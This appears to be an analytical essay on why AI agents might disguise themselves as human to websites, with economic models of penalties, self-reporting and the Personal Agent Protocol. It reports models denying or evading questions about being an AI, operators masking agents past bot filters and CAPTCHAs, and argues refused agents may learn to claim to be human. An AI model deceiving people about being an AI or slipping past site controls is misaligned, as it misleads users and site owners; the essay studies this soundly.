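OpenAI has separate rules for its customers and its models. *Prohibition on Deceptive AI Personas and Impersonation*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports that OpenAI prohibits people from building systems that deny being AI when users genuinely ask. For its models, OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override. In its March post, it doesn't explain how this applies to questions about being an AI. If instructions can override the default there too, a model might obey an operator's order to pose as human even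 though OpenAI forbids the operator to give it.

Published compliance measurements provide little information on this point. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the company's rules for text conversations. Overall compliance ranged from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. They give no separate figure for whether models deny being an AI, and the public test leaves out agents, which OpenAI evaluates internally.

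*RealityTest* is again the best outside evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon after publishing the constitution, admitted to being an AI 66 percent of the time in the assigned roles. Anthropic's rule forbids denial but doesn't clearly forbid evasion, so some of the remaining 34 percent of responses may have complied with it. Counting each model's evasions and lies separately would measure compliance better.

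### When the software conceals the agent

The model behind an agent like Comet's may work only from screenshots, while the operator's software fills in a User-Agent string that the model can't see or change. A shop that finds a browser's name in that string therefore can't conclude that the model lied. In Anthropic's undercover mode, by contrast, the model itself was told not to mention AI.

The distinction determines what would fix the problem. A model that tells a seller it is human would have to be trained to be honest, but that training wouldn't affect a string the model is never shown, which would have to be changed directly. The two cases are harder to separate when an agent writes its own program to fetch pages, because the model can then choose the string.

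When software conceals that an agent is an AI, the model may also be less likely to learn to lie. If the software gets the agent past every filter, the model is rarely refused and has little reason to look for a way around a refusal. An agent that declares itself is refused more often, so its model has more chances to discover that a false claim works. Operators that declare their agents therefore have a particular reason to check what their models do after a site refuses access.

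### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained agents under a status-based rule and checked whether they learned to misreport. Such an experiment would directly test the learning argument, but it seems to be missing from the published research.

The experiment looks feasible. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same shopping tasks in simulated stores. One copy's stores would turn away any agent that said it was an AI, and the other's would serve everyone. The software would give the same neutral signals for both copies, so any false claim would have to come from the model. The researchers would count how often each copy claimed to be human in the stores, then test both in a setting neither had seen, such as a phone call to a restaurant.

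If the copy from the strict stores also lied more on the phone, that would be good evidence for the whole argument. If it lied more only in the stores, developers would have a narrower problem, which they could look for wherever their agents are refused. A third copy, trained in the strict stores with a grader that penalizes false claims, would show whether the penalty makes the model honest or only teaches it to lie where the grader doesn't check.

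## Rules under which honest declaration pays

A website controls much of what operators gain by misreporting, even though it can't control how they train or disguise their agents. An operator gains by misreporting when V(a_H − a_D) > qL, that is, when the visits it loses by declaring its agent are worth more than the penalty it expects for disguising it. To make honest declaration more attractive, a rule-maker can admit declared agents more often, make disguises fail more often, catch more of the disguised agents that get in, or punish them harder.

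### Four ways to change the incentive

In the measurements by Chen and colleagues, sites refused a full browser 19.3 percent of the time when it called itself ChatGPT-User and never when it called itself an ordinary browser. If sites catch one disguised visit in ten afterwards, and getting caught loses the operator as much as one successful visit is worth, then lying gains the operator 0.193 of a visit's value and loses it 0.1. The table shows how far each quantity would have to change, with the others held fixed, for declaring to do as well as lying.

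| What the sites change | Now | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Declared visits they refuse | 19.3% | 10% |
| Disguised visits they refuse | 0% | 9.3% |
| Disguised visits they catch afterwards | 10% | 19.3% |
| Penalty, in successful visits | 1 | 1.93 |

Turkish Airlines has taken the first approach by opening some of its services to declared agents. According to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean account of a new standard for agents, an agent can look up the airline's fares, flight status and stopovers, and can retrieve a booking with the reservation code and the passenger's surname. It can also search for a business-class upgrade, which the passenger approves before paying. An agent that wants any of this has no reason to pose as a passenger. The main objection is that the site gives up part of the rule it wanted. That doesn't matter if the rule was only a side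 effect of a bot filter, but the approach doesn't help an owner who wants to keep agents out. An owner with a narrower concern can narrow the rule. For example, Cloudflare's customers can now block some agents only on pages that carry ads, as Rijo reports.

Sites use tests such as reCAPTCHA v3 to detect agents disguised as humans. A site that only wants to remove the incentive to misreport could set the passing score quite low, because in this example it needs to stop fewer than one disguised visit in ten. A low passing score would help answer the usual objection that these tests also stop people. Retries are a bigger problem. If each attempt fails 9.3 percent of the time and the operator can try again under a new disguise, fewer than one visit in 100 fails twice.

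Cloudflare caught disguised requests in 2025 by setting up websites that almost nobody knew about and asking Perplexity's assistant what was on them. This method puts no burden on human visitors, but it works only against an operator with a public product that will answer questions, so it can't catch a scraper that sells its data privately. Perplexity disputes Cloudflare's findings.

Perplexity faced harsher penalties when Cloudflare took it off its list of verified bots and Amazon sued it. An operator can't lose more than it has at stake, so neither penalty would deter a new company with no reputation, no verified status and little money. Penalties can also fall on the wrong person. A shop that closes every account its detector flags punishes customers for a disguise their agent's operator chose, along with some customers who never used an agent.

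### A discount for coming forward

Regulators have a similar problem when the people who know about a violation are the ones who would be fined for it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches only some violators. Their main idea is to fine people who report themselves slightly less than they would pay on average if they kept quiet.

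Suppose 300 of the 1,000 factories on a river leak chemicals in a given year. An agency inspects one factory in ten at random, at a cost of $2,000 each, and imposes a $50,000 fine on any that leaked. A factory that leaked therefore expects to pay $5,000. The agency then announces that a factory that reports its own leak will pay only $4,900. If the factories care only about money, all 300 report, and the agency keeps inspecting one in ten of the other 700.

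| | Without self-reporting | With self-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 100 | 70 |
| Cost of inspections | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| Factories that pay | About 30 | 300 |
| What each pays | $50,000 | $4,900 |
| Total fines | About $1.5 million | $1.47 million |

Deterrence hardly changes, because a factory deciding whether to repair a pipe now expects a leak to cost it $4,900 instead of $5,000. But the agency saves $60,000, since it doesn't have to detect the factories that report. Kaplow and Shavell point out that violators also benefit by bearing less risk. A factory that could not survive a $50,000 fine might pay $6,000 to avoid the chance of one, so the agency could charge it more than $5,000 and still get a report.

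The discount works only while the inspections continue. If the agency stopped them, silence would cost nothing and no factory would report.

A rule like this already exists at the software project that promises not to penalize contributors for using AI but rejects their work if it suspects them of hiding that use.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The $4,900 is there partly to discourage leaks, because leaks harm people. Declaring an AI identity is no offence, and an agent that comes to buy a lamp hasn't harmed the shop. Charging it just for being an agent would discourage visits that the shop might want. The closest thing to a leak is the false claim, which a declared agent hasn't made. The theory therefore fits best when an operator has already disguised its agent and is deciding whether to admit it. An intermediary could let an operator that came forward keep its verified status on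 probation, and revoke the status of an operator it had to catch.

Many sites refuse agents that declare themselves and do nothing worse to the disguised agents they detect. Similarly, a regulator that charged factories $50,000 whether they reported or were caught would probably receive few reports.

Self-reporting would also save a website much less than it saves the agency. In the earlier example, 50,000 of a site's million visits came from undeclared agents. If operators declared 45,000 of those visits, the site would still have to screen the other 955,000, so its workload would fall by less than 5 percent. Its detector's flags would also become less reliable. If the detector still caught 95 percent of disguised agents and wrongly flagged 2 percent of people, it would flag 4,750 agents and 19,000 people, so 80 percent of those flagged would be human, up from 29 percent. As more operators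 declare, a site needs more evidence before it punishes anyone, which lets a larger share of the remaining disguised agents escape.

An operator also has less reason to trust a website's offer than a factory has to trust a discount written into law. A shop that welcomes declared agents can later refuse them, and it can use their earlier declarations to identify them.

### Rules about conduct

A conduct-based rule makes a_H equal to a_D, so an agent gains nothing by claiming to be human. Rate limits handle server load this way, and payment controls can handle some kinds of fraud. Stripe says that at businesses that don't accept Link, its payment wallet, Meta's agent Muse pays with a single-use virtual card that covers only the purchase its user approved. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't use the card for a second purchase, and the shop doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent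 entered the number. The card won't stop the agent from buying the wrong item at the approved price.

To deal with cases like the wrong lamp, a shop could hold customers liable for every order placed from their accounts, with the same right of return whether they or their agents placed it. This would address Cloudflare's complaint, which Rijo summarizes, that websites now absorb the cost of disputed purchases. But if customers bore every loss, shops would have less reason to write product pages that agents can read correctly. Customers would also be taking a real risk, since agents failed about 43 percent of shopping tasks in Visa's tests.

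Per-user limits prevent a person from claiming ten free samples by sending ten agents. Under these limits, a user who wants a second allowance has no reason to pass an agent off as a human, but does have a reason to pose as somebody else, for example by opening another account to get around Cloudflare's Hashed User ID.

These limits also miss harm that many agents cause together while each behaves acceptably. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent to arrange dinner on Saturday, and every agent reserves tables at three restaurants, then cancels two an hour beforehand. No agent books twice at the same place or breaks a cancellation policy, but the restaurants have held 3,000 tables for 1,000 parties. People could always have done this, but most didn't bother. A $20 deposit, lost on late cancellation, would make spare bookings expensive for users, but someone who fell ill that afternoon would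 lose the deposit too.

Deposits don't help when there is no particular act to charge for. Suppose a forum has 200 regular members who each write one post a day. If 2,000 people then send agents that each add one polite, relevant post a day, humans write only one post in 11, yet none of the agents' posts deserves a penalty. The forum could cap the total number of posts, but its members would then have to compete with the agents for space. To keep a conversation among people, the forum would have to reserve space for them, which would again be a status-based rule.

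### When agents have to pay

A site that finds agents costly can charge them instead of refusing them. Yelp sells a license for its data, and Cloudflare has tested a system that charges crawlers for each page. A price of this kind is a reason to hide, since a disguised agent reads the same page for nothing. If paying agents always get in, an operator does better by declaring only when the price r satisfies

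r < V(1 − a_H) + qL + g,

where g is anything extra that an agent gets by declaring itself, such as a faster connection.

Suppose a page is worth 2 cents to an operator, disguised visits fail 10 percent of the time, and nobody penalizes them. The operator then loses an average of 0.2 cents per visit by disguising its agent, so it will pay at most that much to declare it. If the site also gives paying agents a format that saves them half a cent of processing, the limit rises to 0.7 cents. The site may consider 1 cent fair because it earns that much in advertising from a human reader. But without the better format, if only one operator in ten is honest enough to pay 1 cent, 1,000 visits bring in $1, whereas a price just under 0.2 cents would bring in nearly $2. A fair price can therefore earn less than a low one unless the site detects more disguised visits or gives paying agents something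 worth the higher price.

A license like Yelp's probably works best with large companies. They have reputations and contracts to protect, so they already expect a larger loss from getting caught. A developer with a few hundred users has less to lose and may not be able to afford a license. Paying by the page suits small operators better because the bill depends on use, though an agent often can't tell whether a page is worth the money before reading it.

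If a site charged people and agents the same amount, nobody would gain by misreporting, but the site would lose readers who won't pay to read one article. Charging only agents gives operators a reason to hide that they are using agents, even where the agent-as-human-proxy principle would justify the price.

### An open standard for personal agents

In October 2026, a group of companies began offering agents better terms for declaring themselves. Dina (2026) reports in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Meta and Sierra, an AI company co-founded by Bret Taylor, were developing the Personal Agent Protocol with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. The protocol's website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, calls current access "all or nothing" because a company either blocks an agent or lets it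 sign in as the user and do anything the user can. Companies then waste effort trying to detect agents, and agents waste effort avoiding detection.

The protocol, nicknamed Poppy, adds steps between these extremes. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval for a booking. The hotel publishes a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on its website, listing the permissions an agent can request and the ways it can connect. Ana's agent reads the file and starts a session as a guest. When it needs her reservation, Ana signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses whether the agent may view her account, make changes, or both. The same session covers the hotel's website, its APIs and any conversation with the hotel's own agent. In those conversations, both sides state whether a person or an AI is speaking. Ana or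 the hotel can withdraw the permission later.

In the model, the protocol raises a_D for the tasks a company chooses to open, and the direct connection adds to g because an agent no longer has to click through pages designed for people. The protocol doesn't oblige companies to admit agents. "Blocked" is still a setting, and companies can choose which personal agents to allow, so Amazon could adopt the standard and still refuse Muse. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers deciding separately whether and how to admit agents.

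Companies can use the standard to identify only the agents that adopt it, although Taylor says it will let them tell bots from people, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*. A declared agent may also be able to do less than a disguised one. If Ana has let her agent view a flight but not change it, the agent can't rebook her at 3 a.m. when the airline cancels. An agent that logs in with her password and presents itself as a browser might be able to. The airline can prevent this only by blocking agents that log in this way, and to do that it still has to detect them.

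The protocol has reportedly spread quickly. Sierra's profile page *Bret Taylor* dates the release of version 1.0 to November 13 and reports that the protocol is on for everyone who uses Muse and enabled for every merchant on Shopify. PyTorchKR counts more than 100 partners and adds that Muse looks for the file on every site it visits. But on November 17, the files of three Shopify stores and the banking service Mercury still followed version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't read. The announcement lists the lender Synchrony among the companies using the protocol, but its text describes Synchrony as exploring what the protocol could do. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined at the launch, but OpenAI's logo was among the partners' by November. Stripe and Shopify also take part in a rival protocol run by Visa, so companies may end up supporting several.

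Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, warns that relying on an open standard can have drawbacks even if it is free to adopt. Most customers will accept whatever permissions the sign-in page recommends, so whoever sets the defaults has a lot of power. A company that sees sessions at many businesses also learns more about demand than any single business can. Neely advises executives to ask whether an uncertified agent could still reach them. If it couldn't, a small operator outside the system would have as much reason to disguise its agent as it has now.

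### Rules that need a human

Votes, opinion surveys and required human approval need a human-only rule, because an agent's participation defeats their purpose however well it behaves. Enforcing the rule requires something different in each case.

An election needs a reliable count of voters and a way to vote that nobody else can observe or control. An online system could let people replace an earlier vote, so a buyer could never be sure which vote counted. But this doesn't work if the buyer keeps the credential.

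A survey needs varied tests and a comparison group of verified humans. Researchers could also try a version of Kaplow and Shavell's discount for self-reporting. Suppose a survey pays $1, and the researchers catch 20 percent of the respondents who send an agent and pay nothing to those they catch. Sending an agent then earns 80 cents on average. If the researchers offered 81 cents to anyone who admitted at the end that an AI had answered, these respondents would earn slightly more by admitting it. The researchers would pay about a cent more for each of those responses and would know which to discard. But honest respondents might take the offer to mean that sending an agent is acceptable.

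When a rule requires approval, the company needs proof that a particular person agreed to a particular action. One implementation of Poppy's first draft handles part of this. In *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026), the company proposes a consequential action as a numbered revision and the user approves that exact revision, so approval for a $40 lamp doesn't cover a $400 one. According to PyTorchKR, signed approvals and payments tied to them are still on the protocol's roadmap. Without a signature from a device the agent can't operate, a company may have to take the agent's word that Ana agreed.

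Requests for approval also have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. If Ana gets 40 a day, she will probably stop reading them. The protocol lets companies mark permissions whose effects are irreversible, and it would be sensible to require her approval for those. Mercury already holds any transfer requested by an agent until the request passes the account's approval policy.

### Extra review for AI-written code

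Employers can create the same incentive as websites. Suppose a company requires a senior engineer to check any code written with AI, and this usually takes a day. An engineer can then usually finish a day sooner by not reporting AI use. The rule relies on engineers' own reports, and some may sincerely believe that a few suggested lines don't count. It also becomes less useful as AI use spreads. In the Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues, 97.8 percent of the engineers used AI to write code, so a similar workforce that reported honestly would send nearly everything for extra review.

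Under-reporting can also mislead the company about whether its rule works. Suppose 600 of 1,000 changes involved AI, and faults occur in 4 percent of the AI-assisted changes and 2 percent of the others. If engineers declare only half of the AI-assisted changes, and the extra review catches half of the faults in those, the declared changes have a fault rate of 2 percent after that review. The undeclared changes, which include the other 300 AI-assisted ones, have a rate of 2.9 percent. A manager who compares the two rates might conclude that AI-assisted code is safer than human code and drop the review.

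A better rule would base the amount of review on what a change could damage. A change to the login system or a customer database would get a senior reviewer whoever wrote it, and a corrected spelling mistake would get none. The company could still ask authors to record their use of AI, so that it could study the results, but it would have to promise that the answer wouldn't affect the review. This rule wouldn't catch authors who submit code they don't understand, a problem that is more common with AI. A reviewer can check for that by asking the author to explain the code, and should ask the same of a person who copied it from a website.
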